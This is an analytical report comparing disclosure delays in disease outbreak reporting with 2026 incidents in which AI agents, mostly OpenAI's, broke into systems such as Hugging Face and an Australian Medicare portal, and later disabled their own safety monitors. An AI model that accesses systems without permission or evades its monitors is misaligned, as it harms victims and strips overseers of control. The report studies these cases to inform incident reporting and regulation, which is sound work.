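Powerful countries choose how much help to give (m) and how strict a ban to impose (b). An extra unit of help is worth 1 + α to them and costs γm, so they choose m = (1 + α)/γ. Tightening the ban by one unit brings a benefit of 1 by keeping out disease, but it disrupts ties worth α and costs λb, so they choose b = (1 − α)/λ. Closer ties therefore bring more help and weaker bans. A state gains from reporting if m > b, that is, if α > (γ − λ)/(γ + λ). The WHO gains from overriding a silent state if m + b > p.

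With γ = 4 and λ = 2, for example, a state reports voluntarily if α is above one third.

| | Isolated state (α = 0.1) | Integrated state (α = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Help after a report | 0.275 | 0.40 |
| Ban after a report | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| State's gain from reporting | −0.175 | +0.20 |
| WHO's gain from publishing, before its political cost | 0.725 | 0.60 |
| If overriding costs the WHO 1 | State conceals | State reports |
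| If overriding costs the WHO nothing | State reports | State reports |

The integrated state reports under either treaty. The isolated state would rather not report, and before the reform it could stay silent because publishing against its wishes would have harmed the WHO more than it helped. After the reform, the WHO would publish anyway, so the isolated state would face the ban whether or not it reported. It therefore reports to protect its reputation.

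In this model, the reform makes the isolated state worse off, because it now faces a strong ban and receives little help, whereas before it faced no ban. The model also assumes that the WHO already knows about the outbreak. The new power gives a government no reason to disclose an outbreak that only its own officials have noticed.

### Less concealment or better detection?

To test the model, Ge counted Disease Outbreak News reports for 151 countries from 1996 to 2019. Countries averaged one report a year, and 74 percent of the yearly counts were zero. Ge measured isolation by how differently a country voted from the United States in the United Nations General Assembly. Ge chose this measure after finding that political distance was associated with stricter travel bans during COVID-19, while economic and geographic distance mattered little.

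From 2005 onwards, reports from countries that voted differently from the United States rose relative to reports from its allies. In the simplest regression, each additional point of voting distance was associated with a rise of about 8 percent in the number of reports plus one (95 percent interval 1 to 14 percent), which would take a country from one report a year to about 1.15. In the regression with the most controls, the rise was 38 percent, which would take the same country to about 1.8.

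The smaller figure is safer, because the larger one comes from a model that replaces the adjustment for worldwide changes from year to year (year effects) with a separate trend for each country. Ge's results list no other term for a general change after 2005. If the model had none, its estimate for isolation would include part of any worldwide rise in reports, since nearly every country votes at some distance from the United States. The estimates with year effects are also fragile. They fell to about 5 percent when Ge used each country's isolation from before the reform, to rule out the possibility that the reform had changed how countries voted, and the one with control variables was no longer statistically significant.

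A rise in reports could come from more outbreaks, better detection, repeated updates or the WHO's use of its power, so Ge tried to rule out each of these explanations.

- For the number of outbreaks, Ge controlled for events in GIDEON, a commercial database that draws partly on medical publications. The result held. This is useful but incomplete, because an outbreak that a government hides well may be missing from GIDEON too.
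- For repeated updates, Ge calculated the number of reports per outbreak. It fell in isolated states after the reform, so longer series of updates do not explain the rise.
- For publication against a state's wishes, Ge removed reports that gave no sign of government cooperation, and the result again held.
- For detection, Ge controlled for hospital beds and basic sanitation, and argued that capacity takes years to build whereas reports rose at once.

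The last of these checks is the least convincing, because hospital beds and sanitation are poor measures of surveillance. The immediate rise also fits poorly with Ge's own explanation, because reports increased in 2005 and the WHO did not have its new power until June 2007. Ge answers that SARS had already shown governments that the WHO might override them. But then the change should have begun in 2003, when many governments also began to improve their surveillance.

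Avian influenza is another possible explanation. After 2003, it drew money and attention to surveillance in countries such as China and Vietnam, which vote very differently from the United States. Ge found that the result does not depend on any single country, but excluding one country at a time would not remove an influence that several shared.

Ge's comparison of diseases is also inconclusive. Reports from isolated states rose more for diseases that worry travellers than for those that vaccines prevent, as expected if the threat of bans affects reporting. But governments and donors may have spent more on detecting the diseases that worry travellers, which could also explain the difference.

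The rise appeared among countries that vote differently from the United States, Britain, France and Germany, but not among those that vote differently from China or Russia. Ge takes this as evidence that Western bans are the ones that matter. A general improvement in detection would not easily explain this pattern, but an improvement concentrated in China and countries that vote with it would, since these countries also vote least like the United States. The finding therefore supports the view that countries concealed less, but does not rule out better detection. A better test would be whether the time from detection to publication became shorter in these countries.

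### When restrictions are justified

Some restrictions may work, even if they discourage honest reporting. Lencucha and Bandara accept that restrictions are justified in some cases, and Ge cites a review that found border measures effective early in an outbreak. A government that gives up a useful border measure to encourage reporting elsewhere puts its own citizens at risk.

A travel ban can protect people only if they learn of the outbreak in time, and the expectation of a ban may delay the news. Suppose that infections double every five days and that a ban stops 80 percent of infected travellers. The outbreak then has to grow fivefold for as many infected travellers to leave as before, which takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 doublings, or about 12 days. If fear of the ban delays the affected government's report by more than 12 days, other countries have less time to prepare than they would have had without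 a ban. A ban that stops half of infected travellers gains only five days.

Whether bans help on balance therefore depends on how many days they delay reporting, which none of these studies has estimated. The answer could also differ between outbreaks, because a ban can cause little delay where journalists or foreign laboratories would reveal the outbreak within a day or two anyway.

Compensation would remove the need to choose between useful restrictions and early reports. Lencucha and Bandara propose a fund for countries that report as required and suffer most from restrictions. The closest precedent they discuss, the World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, paid out late during COVID-19 and had conditions that critics considered too strict. A fund with the same problems would do little to reassure a government deciding whether to announce an outbreak.

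### Animal disease

Animal disease is a useful comparison because a report can immediately lead trading partners to restrict imports of livestock and meat. Countries must notify the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) of exceptional events within 24 hours of confirming them. *Analysing WAHIS Animal Health Immediate Notifications to Understand Global Reporting Trends* (Lin, Beltran-Alcrudo and colleagues, 2023) covers 3,263 such notifications from 2005 to February 2021. The median time was 5 days from the start of an event to confirmation, usually by a national laboratory, and 4 days from confirmation to notification. Only 31 percent of notifications met the 24-hour deadline, and 5 percent were sent 56 days or more after confirmation.

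| Country income | Notifications | Median days from start to confirmation | Median days from confirmation to notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,498 | 4 | 3 |
| Upper-middle | 915 | 6 | 4 |
| Lower-middle | 722 | 5 | 5 |
| Low | 118 | 13 | 8 |

The median for the whole process was 11 days, compared with 49 days from onset to the first WHO report in Kluberg's data on human outbreaks. Fear of trade losses evidently does not make reporting of animal disease slow in general. But this comparison probably overstates the difference in speed, because most of the animal events were recurrences of known diseases, 43 percent came from Europe, and the countries themselves supplied the dates.

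The delay after confirmation is more interesting, because the authorities already know which disease they are dealing with. Lin and colleagues interpret this delay as a measure of transparency, and its median fell from 4 days to 3 over the period. But low-income countries had the longest delays both before and after confirmation, which suggests that shortages of staff and equipment explain some of the delay that looks like reluctance.

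Notifications also came faster for the six most frequently reported diseases than for the rest. These six include foot-and-mouth disease, African swine fever and avian influenza, which can all badly damage trade. If fear of restrictions were the main cause of delay, these diseases should be among the slowest to be reported. Familiarity probably helps, since veterinarians know what to look for and laboratories have the tests ready. Trade may even encourage reporting, because exporters need their customers to trust the veterinary service. Of the events reported, 81 percent involved only domestic animals, and Lin and colleagues attribute the neglect of wildlife partly to veterinary services' interest in the international movement of livestock.

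The same data could miss many concealed outbreaks. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that countries may choose not to report the diseases with the worst consequences for trade. If a country slaughters an infected herd and sends no notification, the outbreak does not appear in the table. The foot-and-mouth outbreaks that do appear may come disproportionately from countries that had already decided to be open about them or could not have hidden them.

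## Disclosure delays in the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, several AI developers had incidents to report in which their AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human supervision, had entered or used other organisations' computer systems without permission. The delays can be measured much like those in outbreak reporting, counting the unauthorised access as the onset. Some incidents went undetected for weeks or months, and others were not made public until long after the developer knew about them. Only two incidents have a date for every step, and nearly all the known cases come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

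### The dates

All dates are in 2026 unless the table gives another year.

| Incident | Event | Developer detects it | Victim or government told | First public word | First to speak publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: file uploaded to support a citation | October 2025 | 25 May | unknown | 16 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: files shared through a public link | April | unknown | unknown | 16 September | OpenAI |
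| Anthropic: three organisations | from April | unknown | unknown | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: German wiki | spring | unknown | unknown | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI: exposed access key | unknown | 25 May | unknown | 16 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | by 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australian government |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
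| OpenAI: RubyGems | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | Third parties |

The dates for the incident at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, are the most reliable because both companies published an account. Hugging Face, the victim, announced the intrusion in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and OpenAI, the developer, gave its dates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

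OpenAI told the Australian government about its agent's breach of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, 83 days after it happened. The dates come mostly from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives them in Australian time. The agent got in early on 19 June and OpenAI emailed the government on 10 September, which were 18 June and 9 September in California. The widely repeated figure of 84 days comes from mixing the two time zones. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days between them.

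The other rows are based on press reports. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives the date of the researchers' report on the wiki, a long-dormant site for German software developers, and Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* places the wiki incident in spring. The two 25 May dates come from Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* gives the months of the two file uploads. Its October 2025 case appears to be the citation case that OpenAI discovered on 25 May. The dates for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

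Where only a month or season is known, the delays below are ranges.

| Incident | Days from event to detection by the developer | Days from detection to first public word | Days from event to first public word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation file | 206 to 236 | 114 | 320 to 350 |
| Public link | unknown | unknown | 139 to 168 |
| Anthropic, earliest breach | unknown | unknown | 91 to 120 |
| German wiki | unknown | unknown | 96 to 187 |
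| Exposed access key | unknown | 114 | at least 114 |
| Medicare portal | up to 54 | at least 43 | 97 |
| Hugging Face | 9 | −4 | 5 |

The negative figure for Hugging Face could not occur in the disease data, because there a public report also counts as detection. The victim of an intrusion and the developer whose agents caused it can each detect it separately. Hugging Face noticed the attack first and published its findings without knowing whose agents were responsible.

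### Slow detection

Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", probably two to four days after it began. OpenAI started investigating after a security alert on 19 July. The next day, nine days after the intrusion began, it connected its agents to the attack, which Hugging Face had already announced.

Around 26 May, 46 days before the intrusion, an internal OpenAI team noticed that agents were getting onto the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the staff on call saw no need to stop the test. Another alert followed on 5 July, six days before the intrusion. The security staff then found that an internal server was seriously compromised and took it offline, but the leaders responsible for the response did not understand how the agents had been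 communicating. Testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some of them should have triggered an earlier response.

The detection date therefore depends on who in the company has to know, much as an outbreak's can depend on whether a hospital's record counts or only the ministry's. By the 7-1-7 rule, which dates detection from the first record in any system, OpenAI detected its agents' unauthorised internet access more than six weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. A measure that starts on 11 July leaves out the weeks in which OpenAI could have prevented the attack.

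OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the estimate is weak evidence of how quickly they would catch a different kind of failure.

Detection took much longer when no victim reported the incident. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only after the Hugging Face attack, when it reviewed old records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had apparently noticed nothing. The citation file took about seven months to detect. Both incidents did far less visible damage than the Hugging Face attack, which probably helps explain why they went unnoticed.

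### Slow disclosure

OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents had attacked the company on the same day it found out, and it told the public the next day. By then Hugging Face had announced the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement, so staying silent would have been risky for OpenAI.

The public seems to have first learned of the earlier signs in May from the reports OpenAI published on 26 August, 92 days after the internal team observed them. Those reports also revealed that agents had used exposed Hugging Face access tokens on 13 and 26 May. OpenAI found no evidence linking the 26 May activity to the July attack. If the May activity counts as a separate incident, its delay to public communication is more than three months, compared with five days for the attack.

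In the Medicare case, at least 29 days passed between OpenAI's internal record and its email to Services Australia. OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable after a review of that size, but OpenAI could have sent a short preliminary warning before finishing its investigation. OpenAI has since conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, Bot Mutiny reports.

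The wait also left the portal open to anyone else who found the weakness. Services Australia took the portal offline on the evening of 15 September, at least 34 days after OpenAI had documented the weakness. OpenAI had been much quicker to tell JFrog, the maker of the server software that its agents had exploited, about a flaw. It did so on 6 July, one day after responding to the compromise. The software industry has long-established habits for reporting a flaw to the company that can fix it, which may explain the speed, while AI developers have had little practice in telling an outside organisation that their own agent has broken in.

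The Australian government was responsible for the last 14 of the 97 days of delay. OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at Services Australia read the message for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, that afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of it on 19 September, and the public announcement came on 24 September, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

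Officials spent part of those two weeks investigating, but the emails also show concern about publicity. On 18 September a member of the minister's staff asked whether OpenAI was going to report the breach publicly. The agency's head of information security said he would seek a commitment that OpenAI would publish nothing "without mutual agreement". A day later, the minister's office suggested briefing the national AI Safety Institute because people would ask when the institute had been told. Although the messages do not prove that anyone delayed the announcement for political reasons, they show that officials wanted control over its timing, even for an incident they had rated as low in impact and for which another party was to blame.

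The emails, as reported by Information Age, show that the Signals Directorate contacted OpenAI's Australian team on 16 September and that Services Australia held several discussions with the company on 19 September. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, mistakenly dates Services Australia's first request to OpenAI for details to 22 September.

The German wiki episode is the clearest case of a developer deciding not to publish. Global News cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew about the episode and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. The researchers published on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day. The date OpenAI found out is unknown, so its share of the delay cannot be calculated. OpenAI had not been planning to announce the case, so the delay could have continued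 indefinitely.

OpenAI also delayed disclosure by saving up cases. Financial Express reports that the company had originally planned to publish several at a time, at longer intervals. On 16 September it published six with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. "Misalignment" is the industry's term for a model acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI had known about at least three of the cases since 25 May. It had discovered two others, from its own training and testing, on 9 July and 9 August, 69 and 38 days before publication. The six did not include the Medicare breach, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier.

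### Who spoke first

Outsiders were the first to publicly report the Hugging Face attack, the Medicare breach, and the incidents involving the wiki and RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Global News notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including the one at RubyGems, only after third parties had reported them. OpenAI was the first to report the incidents involving the file uploads and the access key, which perhaps no outsider could have noticed.

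Only in the wiki case is there good evidence that OpenAI knew about the incident and decided to say nothing. OpenAI could not have announced the Hugging Face attack first, because it did not yet know that its agents were involved. In the Medicare case, it had informed the victim, and a victim may reasonably want time to close a security hole before the problem becomes public.

The Hugging Face case also shows how much an early public statement can leave out. The public learned on 16 July that AI agents had broken into the platform, but not until 21 July that the agents were OpenAI's, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported. Users of the platform could change their access tokens after the first announcement, but until the second, other organisations had no reason to check whether OpenAI's agents had also reached their systems.

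### After September

OpenAI has published incidents faster since it adopted its framework, at least in the two cases with dates. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes incidents on 3 and 6 October that OpenAI published on 20 October, 17 and 14 days later. Both happened during internal coding work, so they are best compared with the two earlier internal cases, which took 69 and 38 days to publish, not counting any time before they were discovered.

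Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that, under the framework, OpenAI aims to publish within six business days when a report is ready and within 12 when a case needs a minor investigation, with a slower track for incidents that involve third parties. OpenAI published the October cases within 12 business days, even counting from the events themselves. Those cases don't show how it would now handle another Medicare breach, which would go on the slower track.

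Recent delays also look short partly because incidents with longer delays have not been disclosed yet. If an incident on 3 October took as long to become public as the Medicare breach did, the public would not learn of it until 8 January 2027.

### Mostly one company

OpenAI accounts for seven of the eight incidents in the table, but this does not show that it is slower to disclose incidents or more accident-prone than its competitors. It searched its old records after July and published some of what it found. A developer that never searches its records has no measured delays, just as an outbreak that is never discovered has none. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also disclosed similar incidents months after they happened, so late reporting is evidently not unique to OpenAI.

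There are too few cases for an average to be meaningful. The two with complete dates took 5 and 97 days to become public, and their mean of 51 days is close to neither. The cases that OpenAI discovered on 25 May and published on 16 September are hardly separate observations, because a single decision to publish them together gave them all the same delay. These are also only the incidents that came to light. OpenAI says that its six reports are not a complete account and should not be used to judge how often such behaviour occurs.

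The cases can establish that particular failures happen. An agent can enter a government system without its developer or the government noticing for weeks. A developer can know about unauthorised activity on someone else's site and not plan to tell the public. One well-documented example is enough to support each of these claims. Claims about the typical delay, or about which developer is fastest, would need many more incidents and some idea of how many remain hidden.

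### Incident databases

No published study appears to have systematically measured disclosure delays in the AI incidents of 2026, and existing incident databases are poorly suited to measuring them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), for example, runs a monitor that classifies AI incidents from news articles. In a typical entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-generated explanation justifies the classification by citing what one article states.

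News articles reliably show when an incident became public, but they often give only the month in which it happened and omit when the developer found out. Using the first article's date as the date of the event would place the Medicare breach 97 days too late and reduce its measured delay to zero. The monitor also can't include incidents the press has not reported. Regulators may come to hold better records, since developers' reports under the European Union's code of practice go to the authorities and not to the public (The Next Web, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

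The outbreak data persistently lacked detection dates, which may be easier to obtain for AI incidents. OpenAI's September reports give the day the company discovered each case. If developers also published the date of the event and the date they told the victim, researchers could calculate each interval directly instead of reconstructing it from leaked or tabled emails.

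## What would predict reporting speed among AI developers and jurisdictions

No published study appears to have tested why some AI developers report incidents sooner than others. The outbreak research suggests six possible predictors: monitoring by the developer, detection by outsiders, press scrutiny, protection for staff who speak out, the commercial cost of disclosure, and a legal duty to report. Monitoring and outside detection seem most promising, because much of the delay in the best-documented slow cases of 2026 came before the developer knew about the incident. The reporting deadlines in the new AI laws don't cover that delay, because they start only when the developer knows.

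### The candidate predictors

| Predictor | Possible measure | Expected effect | Evidence from outbreaks | Fit with the 2026 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring by the developer | Hours from a suspicious action to review by someone who can stop the agent | Faster detection | Moderate | Good |
| Detection by outsiders | Whether the agent left traces in logs that another organisation checks | Faster detection and publication | Weak to moderate | Good, but from few cases |
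| Press scrutiny | Articles about the developer in the month before the incident | Faster publication | Modest, mainly one study | Unclear |
| Protection for staff | Share of technical staff with legal protection | Faster notification | Weak, mostly opinion | No known case |
| Commercial cost of disclosure | A funding round or major launch due within 60 days | Slower publication | Moderate | Unclear |
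| Legal duty to report | Deadline in hours that applies to the incident | Faster notification, same detection | Weak | Hardly tested |

Spending on safety would be a poor measure of monitoring. National income made no visible difference to detection in the African Region, and Chad had a measles surveillance system whose data nobody analysed. OpenAI had a similar problem in June 2026, when staff let a test continue despite an alert. Measuring how long it takes for someone with the authority to stop the agent to review an alert would reveal this failure, which a count of alerts would miss.

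Better monitoring can also make a developer look slower at first, because searching old records turns up incidents with long detection delays. The number of incidents detected within 30 days per agent run would be a fairer measure, because finding old incidents does not lower that rate.

Outside detection depends partly on whether the victim monitors its systems. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days, whereas Services Australia apparently never noticed the one in its Medicare portal. A researcher could ask each victim how long it usually takes to detect human intruders and test whether that predicts how soon it detects an AI agent.

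National press freedom scores are of little use here because most of the large developers are American and would get the same score. Press coverage of each company varies more, but it has to be measured before the incident, because a badly handled incident attracts reporters and would make press attention look like the cause of the delay.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, bars developers from punishing "covered employees" for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The term covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across a breach like the Medicare one would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 protects reports made to the state's attorney general, a federal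 authority or certain colleagues, but not to journalists. This kind of protection should therefore speed up reports to the authorities more than public announcements.

Fear of blame was common among the field epidemiologists whom Talwar and colleagues surveyed, but nobody has measured how many days it delays a report. No employee is known to have been the first to disclose any of the 2026 AI incidents publicly. That could mean staff were afraid to speak, or that few of them knew about the incidents.

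The commercial cost of disclosure is the hardest of the six to measure, because companies do not record that they kept quiet to protect a sale. A forthcoming funding round or product launch is a reasonable proxy, since it gives the company a reason to wait that is unrelated to the incident. If disclosures tend to come just after such events, commercial motives are a likely explanation.

The offer of vaccine had a clearer effect on African countries' meningitis reporting than the threat of trouble for pilgrims. This suggests that rewards for early disclosure may work better than penalties for late disclosure. Protection from legal liability would be one such reward. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, the European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the firm doubts whether this will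 hold in practice.

### What the laws require

The European Union and three American states have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to report certain incidents. The table compares these laws as of December 2026. The European deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice.

| | EU code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
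| What | Serious incidents that a model led to | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
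| Clock starts | When the developer learns its model was involved | At discovery | At a determination, or when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief | When the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| What the public learns | No duty to publish incident reports | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2029 |
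| In force | Yes | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | No, from 1 January 2027 | No, from 1 January 2027 |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The EU AI Act requires these developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but doesn't set a number of days. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, sets deadlines. A developer that follows the code has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for a breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was the cause.

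The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show that they comply with the EU AI Act in ways other than following the code. The act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* states that the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models pose "systemic risk".

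The European code also deals sensibly with the excuse that the facts still need checking. The first report does not need a root-cause analysis, and the developer can state in it what it does not yet know. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Under these rules, OpenAI could have kept checking the facts of the Medicare breach after filing a first report. A developer may combine similar incidents in one report, but the deadline for the first incident still applies, so a developer that saved up cases for months would miss it.

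The three state laws share almost the same definitions. New York's governor signed the final version of its law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois followed in July. Illinois developers have until 2028 to publish a safety framework and arrange audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has no such grace period for reporting incidents, so that duty should begin when the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

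China has much shorter deadlines, although its rules concern cybersecurity incidents in general. Since 1 November 2025, network operators have had four hours to report a relatively serious incident to the provincial cyberspace authority, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to tell the authorities that oversee them. The reports go to the state, not the public. The rules seem to apply to whoever runs the affected network, so it is unclear whether a Chinese developer would have to report that its agent had broken into someone else's network.

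### Whether the 2026 incidents would qualify

Most of the AI incidents of 2026 would probably not count as critical safety incidents under the state laws. The definition has four parts:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident
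- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Capitol News Illinois (2026) gives the damage threshold as $1 million, which would cover far more incidents, but the statute has $1 billion.

None of the 2026 incidents is known to have killed or injured anyone or caused damage on that scale, so deception is the only remaining criterion they could meet. The October incident, in which OpenAI agents disabled their own safety monitors, might qualify, but only if it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, and the developer judges that first. The Medicare breach almost certainly falls outside the definition. The state laws therefore resemble the old International Health Regulations, which did not cover SARS because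 it was not on their short list of diseases.

The European code covers more. The Hugging Face attack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which would have to be reported within five days of OpenAI connecting its agents to the attack. That deadline would have made little difference, because OpenAI told both Hugging Face and the public sooner. In the Medicare case, a five-day deadline would have brought the first report forward by more than three weeks, but the breach might not have counted as serious, since Australian officials had rated its impact as low.

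Even then, the report would have gone to Brussels, and Services Australia could have waited just as long to learn that its portal was open to intruders. Neither the code nor the state laws require a developer to warn the organisation whose system its agent entered, although other laws, such as those on data protection, may require this in some cases.

The penalties for late reporting are also small. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. "Large" means more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a first fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. If staying silent protects a funding round or a big contract, a fine this small is unlikely by itself to make a company report. Damage to the company's reputation from breaking the law could matter more, as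 in Ge's model, where a state reports partly to avoid exposure.

### Why a deadline from discovery leaves detection alone

The time from an incident to the first report is the sum of two delays:

T = D + N

D is the time from the incident to its detection, and N is the time from detection to notification. A legal deadline that starts at discovery limits N but has no direct effect on D. If a developer takes seven months to notice that its agent uploaded someone's files, it can meet a 72-hour deadline and still report the incident about seven months after it happened.

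The table uses the Medicare breach to show what effect each deadline would have had if it had applied. It treats 12 August, 54 days after the breach, as the day of discovery, because OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by then. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on day 83.

| Deadline from discovery | Latest day for the first report | Days saved |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | 57 | 26 |
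| 5 days (EU code, cybersecurity breach) | 59 | 24 |
| 15 days (California) | 69 | 14 |

Earlier detection would have saved more time than the strictest of these deadlines. If OpenAI had noticed the breach within a week and then taken the same 29 days to report it, the report would have arrived on day 36, three weeks sooner than under the 72-hour rule. New York's and California's deadlines differ by only 12 days.

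A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can even discourage a developer from looking for incidents, because searching old records may reveal some that it then has three days to report. Laxminarayan and Malani described a similar disincentive in disease surveillance. The effect on AI developers is probably modest, since they have their own reasons to monitor their agents, but it works against the purpose of the law.

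How a law defines the start of the reporting period still matters. In California, the period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, which leaves some room to argue that an internal investigation has not yet discovered anything. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, it starts once the developer has learned enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Delaying the formal conclusion therefore does not delay the deadline, but the period does not start if the developer has not looked for incidents and so has learned no facts.

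Some of the rules address detection, but none sets a target for how soon a developer should notice an incident. Developers that follow the European code must check media reports, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents, and must tell users and other outsiders how to report them. Large developers in California must publish and follow a framework that describes how they identify critical safety incidents. From 2028, independent auditors in Illinois will check each year whether large developers comply with a similar requirement.

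The 7-1-7 target gives countries seven days to detect an outbreak. AI regulators could set a similar target for detecting incidents and ask developers to publish how often they meet it. Fining developers for every late detection would be a mistake, because the developer that searched its old records most thoroughly would find the most late detections and pay the most.

### When only the developer has the evidence

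Many people can notice an outbreak. Patients visit different clinics, relatives talk to reporters, and travellers fall ill abroad, where another country's laboratory may identify the disease. But an AI incident can happen entirely inside one company. If an agent deceives its monitors during a training run, the only traces may be in the developer's logs. According to act legal, the Commission notes that such evidence is often scattered and that a company may have overwritten it by the time it learns of the incident.

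This changes what the predictors should do. Suppose that a developer has detected an incident and that each day there is some chance that the developer discloses it and some chance that an outsider does. For small chances, the total daily chance is roughly the sum:

h = h(developer) + h(outsiders)

If a developer says nothing about an incident, the news comes out after a median of about 35 days (ln 2 / 0.02) when outsiders have a 2 percent chance per day of revealing it, and never when they have no chance. A developer that expects exposure within weeks also gains less from keeping quiet, so it should be more likely to disclose the incident itself.

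Press scrutiny should therefore matter most for incidents that left traces outside the company, and very little for purely internal ones. Staff protection should matter more for internal incidents, because employees are almost the only people who could disclose them. The outbreak data cannot show whether this difference exists, because nearly every outbreak that reaches Disease Outbreak News has many potential witnesses.

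The 2026 cases are inconclusive on whether incidents are reported faster when outsiders could notice them. The two file uploads that perhaps no outsider could have noticed took at least 139 days to become public, compared with 5 for the Hugging Face attack and 97 for the Medicare breach. But OpenAI published its two internal incidents from October within 17 days, though these are only the internal incidents it chose to publish.

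### Separating companies from countries

OpenAI accounts for seven of the eight main incidents of 2026, and most other large developers are also American. If a study compared one American developer with one Chinese developer and found that the American one disclosed incidents sooner, the cause could be the law, the press, the company's policy or its type of product. No statistical method can separate these explanations with only one company per country, because the country and company variables are identical.

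Adding more American companies would help researchers compare companies but not laws. New York's law applies to any covered model that a company develops, deploys or operates in the state, wherever the company has its headquarters, and the large developers offer their models nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard. Researchers therefore have no group of American developers to whom the laws don't apply.

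The victim's country is a more promising variable to study. OpenAI's agents entered systems in Australia and Germany as well as the United States, so a researcher could compare incidents caused by the same company in different countries. That would show whether laws and officials in the victim's country affect the delay, but not whether the developer's home country does.

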